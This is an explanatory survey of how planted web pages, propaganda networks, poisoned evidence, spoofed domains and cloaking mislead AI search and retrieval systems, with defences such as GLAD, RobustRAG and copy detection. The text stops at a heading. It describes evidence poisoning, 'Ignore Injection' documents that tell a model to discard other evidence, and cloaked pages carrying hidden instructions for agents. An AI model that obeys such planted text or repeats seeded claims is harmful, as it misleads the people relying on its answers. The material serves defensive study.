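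The false claim persisted even after it was publicized. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published a rival page about a later contest in Paris, with herself in first place, but a chatbot still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested this was because his own BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, a denial can strengthen the claim it denies. It shares most of its words with the claim, so it matches the same searches, and a system that gives weight to the number of mentions may count it as support.

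Germain had also published a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the host searched for the subject during the interview, Google's AI Overview presented Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, whom Germain had invented, as a real officer who directed traffic with hoops. A single page could still determine the answer when nobody had debunked its claims, whatever had changed for hot dogs.

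Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. The critics he interviewed thought the companies were doing too little. Search specialists told him that search engines had long been able to resist such basic tricks, but that AI answers had made the tricks effective again.

### Generative engine optimisation

Businesses use the same method for profit. Generative engine optimisation means writing and arranging web pages so that AI systems retrieve them and repeat their content. It succeeds search engine optimisation, which aims to rank pages high in a list of links. Much of it is harmless, as when a hotel states its prices clearly enough for a program to extract them. It becomes a problem when a company publishes a list of the ten best products in its field and puts its own first.

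Germain cited a study in which ChatGPT drew on such a list in "something like 44 percent" of searches for the best product in a category. He was speaking from memory, so the figure is approximate. He also found AI answers that relied on a company's fake study of its own medical product, and others that took financial advice from sponsored articles.

A reader looking at search results can see that a ranking comes from a company's own website and discount it. An AI answer may repeat the ranking but name the company only in a link, or not at all, and fewer people follow the links. Germain said that the traffic Google sends to other sites had fallen by as much as 70% for some kinds of search since AI Overviews appeared.

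Narrow commercial questions, such as which accounting software suits a small dental practice, are often data voids because few people apart from the sellers have a reason to write about them. A seller who publishes a list of recommendations gains from the answer, and a system that adds up several sellers' lists is counting advertisements. Checks on a document's history won't catch this, because each list may be authentic, unaltered, current and independent of the others.

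### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It has 150 domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

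On 6 March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez reported that the chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time, and argued that the network was deliberately trying to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues tested that argument six weeks later and found that chatbots repeated the claims much less often.

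| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 6 March 2025 | 15 October 2025 (tests on 22 April) |
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Questions | Claims from the Pravda network | 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's |
| Scoring | Repeated, debunked or inconclusive | Supported the false claim or did not |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.5% of answers | 5% (21 of 416 answers) |
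| Cited the network | Seven of the ten chatbots | 8% (34 of 416 answers) |

#### Why the two figures differ

Alyukov and colleagues object that the NewsGuard report did not include its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, used obscure prompts designed to evade the chatbots' safety filters, and mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The last charge doesn't fit the published breakdown. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard counted 48.2% of answers as correctly identifying the disinformation and 18.2% as inconclusive, separately from the 33.5% that repeated it. Nukta's figure of seven counts the chatbots that cited Pravda. Some answers that debunked the disinformation also cited the network's pages, so this figure is a poor measure of how many chatbots repeated it.

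The criticism of the prompts is stronger. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain its answer and list its sources. A prompt that assumes the false claim is true is likely to get more agreement. But the choice of subjects can't explain the whole gap. The five questions adapted from NewsGuard produced 160 answers, so even if all 21 false answers had come from those questions, the rate would be only 13%. The rest of the gap must come from a mix of wording, scoring, chance and differences between the chatbots. The ten chatbots NewsGuard tested, listed in AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025), included products from all four companies in the later audit and six others, such as Perplexity and Mistral's le Chat.

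The 5% is also less precise than one would expect from 416 answers. Alyukov and colleagues put each question to four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which makes 32 answers per question. Repeated answers from the same chatbot differed on average in 3% to 4% of cases for three of the chatbots and 17% for Gemini. The results are therefore stable across repeats, but the audit covers only 13 questions, and another 13 could have given a noticeably different rate. The researchers call it preliminary. Both audits describe models from early 2025, and neither percentage should be used as an estimate for current ones.

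#### Whether the citations point to data voids

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if the network had influenced chatbots in general, its pages would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, whereas if data voids were responsible, the pages would appear mainly where other coverage was scarce.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and widely debunked | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
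| Adapted from NewsGuard | Whether Azov fighters burned an effigy of Trump | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Modelled on particular Pravda stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The pattern fits the data-void explanation, but similar wording may also account for some of the citations. The most specific questions were on poorly covered subjects, and the researchers also modelled them on stories that appeared only on Pravda sites. Search programs rank pages higher when their wording resembles the question. Separating the two effects would require asking about obscure subjects in neutral words and well-covered subjects in Pravda's words.

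The citations also explain few of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited one, more than a quarter of all its answers, and Grok-2 gave the other six. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 false answers have no visible connection to the network. Those answers might come from other websites or from training data, or the models might have invented them. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is less likely, because several chatbots gave the same false answers and none made up web addresses, but they did not test the alternatives.

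Most of the answers that cited Pravda were cautious but not very helpful. Of the 30 that did not use the link as support, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The other third presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer identified a Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation. A reader who sees a propaganda page listed beside ordinary news may reasonably conclude that the claim is still unsettled.

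### Deliberate seeding and scarcity

Manipulation and data voids, which Alyukov and colleagues present as competing explanations, are better understood as conditions that often work together. Someone has to write the false page, and honest pages have to be scarce enough for it to rank highly. The creators of bixonimania and the hot-dog championship planted their pages deliberately, and the pages worked because they had no competition. Likewise, the absence of Pravda links from answers about NATO forces shows that any attempt to influence those answers failed where journalists had covered the subject well. It doesn't show that nobody was trying to influence them.

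Alyukov and colleagues' best argument against targeted manipulation is that the Pravda network's sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure claims. This is reasonable evidence of the network's method but weaker evidence of its intent, since a publisher of 3.6 million articles a year will fill many voids without looking for them. NewsGuard regarded influence over chatbots as the network's main goal, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). A low success rate doesn't refute that, but it makes the goal less alarming. Alyukov and colleagues also warn that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets, and that public alarm about disinformation can lower trust in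 accurate news.

Seeding and scarcity need different responses. A developer can respond to seeding by identifying the publisher and excluding its sites or giving them less weight. The 150 domains of the Pravda network should count as one source at most, because they copy from the same pool of material. These measures work against a known network, but not against a journalist's personal website or a new blog.

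Subjects with few pages need more and better ones. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search companies work with news organisations to cover neglected subjects in advance. They also suggest that search engines pass their warnings about data voids to chatbots that use their results. Google already shows such warnings on some searches, though inconsistently. Advance coverage would help with foreseeable rumours, such as those about laboratories in Armenia, but not with a newly coined name for a made-up disease, because newsrooms can't anticipate it.

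### When a system should decline to answer

For a coined name, the system has to detect that it has too little evidence. Even a question-answering system with no "not enough information" label could report that it found only one page, on the website of the person the page praises, and no independent confirmation. That answer would have been correct for the hot-dog ranking on the first day, before anyone had exposed the ranking.

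A rule that requires two independent sources for everything would be too strict. Many true statements have only one source, such as the opening hours of a village café. The café's own page is the best possible evidence of when it opens, though poor evidence that it serves the best coffee in the county. The system therefore has to ask whether other sources would have mentioned the claim if it were true. Bayes' rule gives the effect of their silence:

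odds after the search = odds before × P(silence if true) / P(silence if false)

One story in the later audit claimed that a missile had killed several NATO generals. In this example, the claim starts at even odds. If it were true, the chance that no independent outlet reported it might be 2%. If it were false, the chance that no outlet mentioned it might be 90%. Finding no coverage then multiplies the odds by 0.02 / 0.90, or about 0.022, which leaves a probability of roughly 2%. For the café, finding no coverage is about 95% likely whether or not the stated hours are correct, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. These numbers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values.

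By this test, a lone page is weak evidence for a disease that supposedly affects people who use screens, because dermatologists would have written about it. It is also weak evidence for an international championship that the local press didn't cover. The claim about Sergeant Chen is harder to judge, because a police officer could have an unusual habit without attracting much attention. The right response there would be to name the source and leave the matter open.

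Failing to find a report counts as evidence against a claim only after a thorough search. A system that reads ten passages chosen for their similarity to the question may miss a report that exists, especially one in another language or behind a paywall. The mistake in the case of the 183 Pakistani visas was to treat such a gap as a refutation. A system that has searched only briefly should say that it has not found confirmation, and search again before it calls the claim false.

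The threshold should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Germain advises people to find the original source for anything that concerns their health or money, and a developer can build the same caution into the system. Neither a wrong answer nor an unnecessary refusal about hula-hooping does much harm. A wrong answer to a medical question may lead someone to treat an imaginary disease and neglect a real one, while a refusal that recommends a doctor usually causes a delay. The delay can be serious too, so the refusal should include the information the system does have, such as the common causes of sore eyes and the symptoms that need urgent attention.

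## Filtering and weighing what is retrieved

A developer who can't keep false pages out of a corpus can still filter or weigh the search results before the system uses them. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, sorts defences by the stage where they work: searching, reordering the results, writing the answer, or tracing a bad answer back to its documents. Before the system answers, a developer can remove passages that don't fit with the rest, generate a separate answer from each passage and choose among them by vote, or restrict and score the sources. Removal and voting both treat agreement as a sign of truth, so they are weak against false documents that agree with one another.

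### Removing outliers

An outlier filter compares the retrieved passages with one another and drops the odd ones. Which passages count as odd depends on how the designer expects an attacker to behave. The clustering defence that He and colleagues tried against Fact2Fiction discards the texts that are most alike, while GLAD, a filter by Qazi and colleagues at the University of Galway, discards those that differ from the rest. Qazi and colleagues expected a planted sentence to lie slightly apart from the other results because it must resemble the claim to be retrieved but contradicts the genuine evidence.

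GLAD takes the 20 sentences nearest to a claim and gives each one two scores. The geometric score uses the embeddings that the search has already computed:

coh(eᵢ) = [1 / (k − 1)] × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over every j other than i

S_geo(eᵢ) = 1 − coh(eᵢ)

Here k is the number of retrieved sentences, eᵢ is one of them and vᵢ is its vector. The coherence of a sentence, coh(eᵢ), is its average similarity to the others, and low coherence gives it a high suspicion score.

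Suppose a search returns four genuine sentences and one false one. Sentences on the same side have a similarity of 0.8, and sentences on opposite sides have 0.5. Each genuine sentence then has a coherence, or average similarity to the other sentences, of (3 × 0.8 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.725. Its suspicion score is one minus that, or 0.275. The false sentence scores 0.5, so the filter removes it first. But if three sentences are false and two are genuine, each false sentence scores 0.35 and each genuine one 0.425, so the filter removes the genuine sentences first. The formula measures agreement rather than truth, so it favors whichever side has more sentences.

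The lexical score looks at words instead of embeddings. A program lists the words and word pairs in each sentence, gives more weight to those that few of the other sentences contain, and sorts the sentences into three clusters. It treats the largest cluster as genuine, on the principle that real evidence about one claim shares a vocabulary:

S_lex(eᵢ) = 0.6 × d(eᵢ, c*) + 0.4 × (1 − |C(eᵢ)| / k)

The first term grows with the sentence's cosine distance d from c*, the centre of the largest cluster. The second is larger when the sentence's own cluster, which has |C(eᵢ)| members, is smaller. In a set of 20 sentences, the second term is 0.36 for a sentence in a cluster of 2 and 0.12 for one in a cluster of 14. GLAD rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 within the set, averages them, and passes the ten least suspicious sentences to the verifier.

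### The Galway experiment

Qazi and colleagues tested GLAD on two collections of claims with evidence from the web. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims, about 248,000 evidence sentences and three labels. LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims, about 627,000 evidence sentences and six labels. They used a small Google model to generate five false sentences for each training claim, intended to push the verdict towards a particular wrong label. These sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC evidence and 7.4% of the LIAR-RAW evidence, but took as much as 35.2% of the places in the search results.

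Qazi and colleagues measured the damage with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. In a single run on LIAR-RAW, F1 fell by up to 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148, and averages over five runs show a similar loss of 48% to 50%. On RAWFC the average loss was only about 7%. They suggest that LIAR-RAW's six labels make the attack easier, because evidence only has to move a verdict by one step to make it wrong.

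The researchers planted text only in the training evidence, and the verifier searched clean evidence when they tested it. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a developer trains a verifier on a contaminated collection. The verifier sees examples in which the evidence conflicts with the correct label, and presumably learns to misread clean evidence. The 46.9% does not estimate how often planted text would mislead a sound verifier during a search, which is closer to what He and colleagues measured.

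The comparison included two older filters. TrustRAG, by Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), is not the blockchain system of the same name. In the version tested here, it clusters the embeddings into two groups and discards the smaller one. RAGDefender, by Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), groups passages by their wording and then measures how isolated each one is. The ranges below cover two embedding models, and the ranges for sentences removed also cover both collections.

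| Filter | Planted sentences removed | Share of F1 loss recovered on LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| GLAD | 70–86% | 73–80% |
| GLAD's geometric score alone | 57–78% | 45–54% |
| TrustRAG | 54–72% | 47–70% |
| RAGDefender | 27–38% | 3–8% |
| GLAD's lexical score alone | 17–27% | 4–14% |

RAGDefender's developers reported 94% detection, but they tested it on texts that an algorithm had optimised for the search. Such texts tend to read as nonsense, which makes them easier to detect than fluent ones. TrustRAG did much better than RAGDefender, and it matched GLAD on RAWFC with one of the embedding models.

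GLAD always discards ten of its 20 sentences, so discarding ten at random would remove about half the planted ones. Its detection rate of 70% to 86% is therefore a real but moderate improvement over chance. The lexical score alone does worse than chance because it mostly removes genuine evidence, yet adding it to the geometric score raised detection in all four settings, which surprised the researchers.

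Leaving GLAD on when there was no attack changed F1 by at most 0.012, less than the variation between runs. This matters because developers seldom know whether an attack is under way. However, the false sentences all came from one model, and the attacker did not know about the filter. Qazi and colleagues point out that an informed attacker could copy the vocabulary of the genuine results, and they call testing this the most pressing next step.

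### A separate answer from each passage

An ordinary RAG system joins all its passages into one input, where a single planted passage can change how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question separately from each passage. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer based on it. The model may also reply that it doesn't know. A program then combines the answers.

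For a multiple-choice question, the program can count votes. Suppose seven of ten passages lead the model to answer A and three lead it to answer B. Each time an attacker replaces a passage for A with one for B, the change moves one vote from A to B and shifts the margin by two.

| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

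Answer A still wins if one passage is replaced with a planted one, and ties if two are. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, because each passage counts for only one vote.

Xiang and colleagues' main rule covers an attacker who adds passages and so pushes the lowest-ranked ones off the list. If the attacker adds n passages, the winner is safe when its lead among the remaining genuine passages is greater than n. In the example, if two new passages push out two that support A, A leads by only five votes to three, which isn't enough. If they push out two that support B, A leads by seven to one and is safe.

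Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps the keywords that reach a threshold. A keyword must appear in at least two of ten usable answers under the settings for short questions. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without the retrieved passages. Another version combines next-word probabilities across passages to generate the answer one word at a time.

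This structure lets Xiang and colleagues prove that some answers will stay correct. With one planted passage in ten, they could guarantee 69% to 71% of the answers to multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of the answers to short questions, on two small models of 7 billion parameters. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence, but not if the attacker controls five of the ten passages. In tests with planted false statements, attacks on short questions succeeded 3% to 15% of the time, down from 37% to 80%. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system to answer, and the biographies it wrote from clean evidence usually scored lower because keywords lose detail.

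Answering from each passage separately also works poorly for claims that need several passages together. If the evidence that the founder of Acme was born in France is spread across three passages, a model that reads them one at a time should answer "I don't know" three times. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into sub-questions with a vote on each. Fact2Fiction plants texts for each likely sub-question, so every vote would need a majority of genuine passages to withstand it.

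### Contradictions and search rank

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them to choose documents. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The program then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model answers from the full text of that set. If two sets are equally large, the program chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. In the paper's example, documents 1, 2 and 3 form one such set and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another, so the program keeps documents 1, 2 and 3.

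Because the model reads whole documents again, it loses less detail than with keywords. The researchers planted a prompt injection in the top-ranked of ten documents and used GPT-4o-mini to answer:

| Method | Short questions, no attack | Short questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| RobustRAG with keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
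| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

The short-question figures are accuracy, and the biography figures are scores out of 100 from another language model. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements without hidden commands. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the list is long, and the contradiction detector rarely errs. The detector they used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

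For long lists, the method draws 20 small samples, favouring documents near the top. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so the tenth has 39% of the first one's chance and the fiftieth about 0.6%. The researchers favour high-ranked documents because they think search companies have spent two decades making high positions difficult to fake. Xiang and colleagues had refused to use rank because attackers can manipulate it.

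Both positions are reasonable, but for different questions. It would be hard to push a false page to the top of the results for "best-selling sedan in the US", where established sites compete. In a data void, a false page may rank first for lack of competition, and a preference for high-ranked results would then favour it.

### Five copies of one press release

Suppose that five of the seven passages supporting A copy one press release. A then has three independent sources, the release and two others, and B also has three. If each independent source gets one vote, the seven-to-three lead becomes a tie before anyone has attacked the system.

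Counting seven passages for A treated each one as a separate piece of evidence. The guarantees depend on a related assumption, that an attacker controls only a limited number of passages. If the press release is false, its author has obtained five votes by writing one document that other websites reprinted. ReliabilityRAG would make this worse. The seven passages for A don't contradict one another, so they form the largest consistent set, and the model would never read the three for B. Schlichtkrull raises a similar objection to RobustRAG, noting that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together.

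Language models can make the same mistake without a formal vote. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from made-up sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. Schuster's correction reduced the repetition effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

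#### How copying shows

Database researchers met this problem years before RAG, when they tried to merge data from websites that listed the same facts. The central idea, set out in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), is that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two careful pupils will both name Paris as the capital of France, but if both name Lyon, one has probably copied the other.

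We can quantify this with Bayes' rule. Suppose two websites each get 90% of their facts right, and a wrong answer can take ten equally likely forms. If one site copies from the other, it copies 80% of its entries and finds the rest itself.

| What the two sites share | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | 0.1 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.1% | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 8.02% | 80 |
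| The correct answer | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 88.2% | 1.09 |

The method in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) estimates how likely it is that one source copied another. Using invented figures, one shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 80, while one shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.09. A disagreement lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.2. In the paper's example, ten sources list the capitals of five American states. The calculated probability that two sources are independent is 0.00004 for one pair and 0.79 for another.

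A program can recognise a shared mistake only if it has the right answer, which is what it is meant to find. It therefore starts with an assumption, for example that all sources are equally accurate, and estimates copying, truth and accuracy in turn until the results stabilise. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes how DEPEN, a 2009 model, then gives less weight to the votes of any source it identifies as a copier. However, if a large majority of sources repeat a copied falsehood at the start, the first round may accept it as true and treat the copies as independent agreement.

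The method also can't detect copying from a source that makes no mistakes, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. Many models consider only direct copying between two sources, and miss chains of copies or several copies of a common original. *Data Fusion* (2015) includes a common origin in its definition of copying, but leaves it out of the calculation to keep the mathematics manageable. The main obstacle for a RAG system is that the statistical test needs many facts from the same pair of sites, and a packet usually contains only one claim per page. The test is therefore better suited to a company that has records on each site over time.

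A newer approach asks a language model to trace each page's evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs an evaluator to find the "evidence root" of each cited source, the place where its support for the claim originated. Reprints of one press release or agency report share a root, as do paraphrases of it that add no fact-gathering. Two reporters who interviewed witnesses to the same event have separate roots, because each account is a check on the other. The evaluator returns the number of distinct roots, which in the example would be three for both A and B.

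This works on a single claim, but it depends on what the pages reveal about their sources. A website may reprint a release without saying so, and a planted page can describe interviews that never took place. A developer can also look for long stretches of identical wording, shared quotations and links to the same document. When the roots are evenly divided, the system should report a conflict, because extra copies are not a reason to choose A.

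### Verifiers given true and false documents together

The *GPE* benchmark by Wang and colleagues has 638 claims about politics, entertainment, science, medicine, history and everyday life, each with one of six labels from "true" to "false", or "uncertain". Every verifier receives the same three documents for each claim. The researchers replace none, one, two or all three, for poisoning ratios of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

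They used four types of poison, three of them named after earlier work. FakeGPT documents are fluent misleading articles, and PoisonedRAG documents argue for the opposite of the correct label. An adaptive tampering attack (ATA) changes a decisive name, figure or other fact in a genuine document. Ignore Injection documents look official and contain an instruction to disregard the other evidence.

Four verification methods each ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. The Direct method asks the model for a single judgement. RAFTS writes arguments for and against the claim before it judges them, SAFE checks individual facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. Averaged over these eight combinations, accuracy fell as follows:

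| Poison | None replaced | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeGPT | 51% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG | 51% | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| ATA | 51% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| Ignore Injection | 51% | 41% | 33% | 15% |

The column for one replaced document is the most informative because two of the three documents are still genuine. If each genuine document were enough on its own to label the claim correctly, a vote among the three would favor the correct label two to one. None of the four methods takes such a vote, and replacing one document cut their average accuracy by almost half.

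Elaborate procedures did not reliably help. With one tampered document, the Direct method was the most accurate on both models, at about 39%. The accuracy of RAFTS on GPT-5.4 fell from 51.7% to 9.2%, possibly because it has to construct a case for each side, and one false document can supply the whole case for one side. Its score on a second measure, which gives partial credit for a label close to the right one, fell less sharply, from 82.5 to 61.4, which suggests that many of the wrong labels were still close to the right one. SAFE was no safer than the Direct method, though it used about four times as many tokens per correct verdict on clean evidence with DeepSeek.

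STEEL on GPT-5.4 resisted hidden instructions well, scoring 42.8% when all three documents contained them, but it scored 6.3% with three tampered documents. These experimental results directly support Schlichtkrull's argument about attacks by content.

Wang and colleagues didn't test GLAD, RobustRAG or any other filter designed for poisoned evidence, so *GPE* is more useful for showing the size of the problem than for comparing solutions. Even on clean evidence, the best combination got only 53.9% of the six-way labels right.

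### Restricting and scoring sources

When most of the retrieved documents are false, a system can't detect this by comparing them with one another. It needs outside information, and the simplest kind is a judgement about who published each document. An allowlist limits the search to approved sources. Source scoring keeps all sources but gives some publishers more weight, or attaches notes on publishers' reliability for the model to read. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, such notes worked better on average than sentences refuting the documents.

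A restricted collection can leave many questions unanswered. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured this for Evrópuvefurinn, an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. Before Iceland's referendum on reopening membership talks, they put 287 questions to the system twice, once with it searching about 670 expert-written, editor-approved articles and once with it searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs judged the answers.

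| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Evaluations that found it unanswered | 51.5% | 8.5% |
| Answers with at least one source flagged | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Grounds on which reviewers could flag a source | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |

The curated collection lost about half the questions and the open web about one in twelve. The flagging rates aren't directly comparable, because reviewers applied different standards to the two kinds of source. They never asked whether the approved articles were trustworthy, but they raised that objection in 87 of the 110 open-web flags, most often because a page was partisan or an opinion piece.

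In 87% of its failures, the curated system returned a response that the articles didn't contain enough information. When it did answer, reviewers found 87% of its answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the open web, with no significant difference in factual accuracy. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so some of the lost coverage reflects the collection's age. A well-maintained collection should lose less, although it would cost more to run.

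Developers who check only the quality of answers will miss some that rely on poor sources. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% versus 93%), and reviewers found no significant difference in how well they read.

Telling the model which sources to prefer had little effect. Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions through the open-web system with and without a list of trusted websites in its instructions. Listed sites received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. Because the model can ignore a list in its instructions, a developer who wants to rely on an allowlist has to enforce it in the program that runs the search.

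Someone also has to choose the sources on the list. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of public bodies doing this, because deciding which sources citizens may see can turn into editorial control. They mention letting users choose the permitted websites as a lighter alternative. A short enforced list is easy to justify for a hospital's drug guidelines, where refusing to answer does less harm than relying on a bad source. For a political question, a system might search widely and label the sources so that readers can judge them.

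An allowlist approves publishers rather than individual pages. A list of peer-reviewed journals would have admitted the *Cureus* article that cited the bixonimania hoax, at least until its retraction. An allowlist also identifies a publisher only by name or web address, so it admits anything served from an approved address, whoever wrote it.

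## Spoofed and substituted sources

Substituted evidence can pass an allowlist because its citation looks right, even though the text isn't what the named source published or what other readers see. Suppose someone wants an AI system to report that Northmoor Hospital's antibiotic course lasts fifteen days instead of five. How they can do it depends on what they control:

| Form | What the person controls | What the person does | Check most likely to catch it |
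|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonated publisher | A lookalike address | Copies the hospital's site to an address with one letter changed and edits the guideline there | Comparing the address with the hospital's real one |
| Cloaking | The server behind the real address | Shows "fifteen" to AI crawlers and "five" to people | Fetching the page under several identities |
| Lapsed domain | An address the hospital once used | Buys it after the hospital stops renewing it and publishes an edited guideline there | Looking up the address's history |
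| Altered stored copy | An archive or cache | Changes the number in the saved guideline | Comparing copies held by different archives |

If the system records only the publisher and title, the citation in all four cases looks the same as a citation of the genuine guideline.

### Impersonated publishers

A domain is the part of a web address that someone registers and renews. Anyone can register one that resembles a publisher's, with a changed letter or a different ending, and copy the publisher's logo and layout. The Doppelganger campaign did this on a large scale. In September 2022, EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, reported that operators based in Russia had cloned the websites of at least 17 news outlets, including *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and *The Guardian*, to publish invented articles against support for Ukraine. The operators also filtered visitors by country, so an investigator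 elsewhere might see a harmless page. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice seized 32 domains that it linked to the campaign.

The operators built these clones for people, who mostly reached them through social media, and it isn't clear how often the clones appeared in AI answers. But they are probably effective against AI systems too, because a model that receives only an article's text gets the newspaper's name without a web address to check. The name also influences the model, as Schuster's tests of source preferences showed.

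The search program should check a page's address before the model reads the page. It can compare the domain, character by character, with a list of publishers' genuine domains, and reject any page presented as a listed publisher's but hosted on a different domain. This catches changed letters that a person may overlook. The registration date is a useful second check, because a decades-old newspaper is unlikely to have registered its only domain last month.

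The list protects only the publishers on it, and a regional newspaper or a small hospital probably won't be on it. A recent registration date proves little about a new organisation. Large publishers run many domains and add new ones, so a strict program will reject some genuine pages. Searching the publisher's own site for the headline can resolve doubtful cases, unless the publisher has removed the article.

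### Pages that show AI systems other content

Cloaking means serving different content to different visitors depending on who they appear to be. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes three signals a server can use. The server can look for a known crawler's name in the user agent, a short text that browsers and crawlers send to identify themselves. It can also check the visitor's network (IP) address against a list, or use the fact that some crawlers don't run JavaScript, the code that builds many modern pages.

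Since long before AI search, spammers have shown search engines a more attractive page than the one people reach when they click. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on web archives, notes that malicious sites also hide their harmful version from security companies' crawlers.

Demonstrations in 2025 applied cloaking to AI systems. *A Whole New World* uses it to deliver hidden instructions on pages that only AI agents receive. SPLX, an AI security testing vendor, built websites that gave AI tools false information about a person while showing human visitors a different account, and the tools repeated the false information. SPLX sells protection against such problems and tested websites it had built itself, so its demonstrations show that cloaking can work but not that anyone is using it.

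Nobody seems to have independently measured how common cloaking is. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for AI agents, mentions a suitable tool, which fetches a shop's pages under the names of several AI crawlers and compares each result with what a browser receives. However, a simple count of mismatches would overstate the amount of cloaking, because many will have innocent causes, such as a site showing an error message to a crawler it blocks. AI crawlers are the visitors that site owners most often exclude completely in robots.txt, the file that sets out which programs may read a site. One large network also blocks AI agents by default from pages with advertisements on new domains.

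#### How easily a site can recognise a crawler

Kirchner and colleagues measured this for eight web archives, services that save copies of pages. They set up pages at random, unguessable addresses on ten domains and asked only one archive to save each page, so the first visitor had to be that archive's crawler. They did this at least 195 times for each archive.

Seven of the eight archives used 19 network addresses or fewer, and three of them used only one. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the most popular, had used all 19 of its addresses after saving 21 pages. The exception was Archive.today, which used 47 addresses on 27 networks, with new ones still appearing when the measurements ended. A site owner could therefore learn to recognise most of the archives in an afternoon. AI crawlers may be even easier to recognise, because companies such as OpenAI publish the names their crawlers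 use.

#### Fetching from several vantage points

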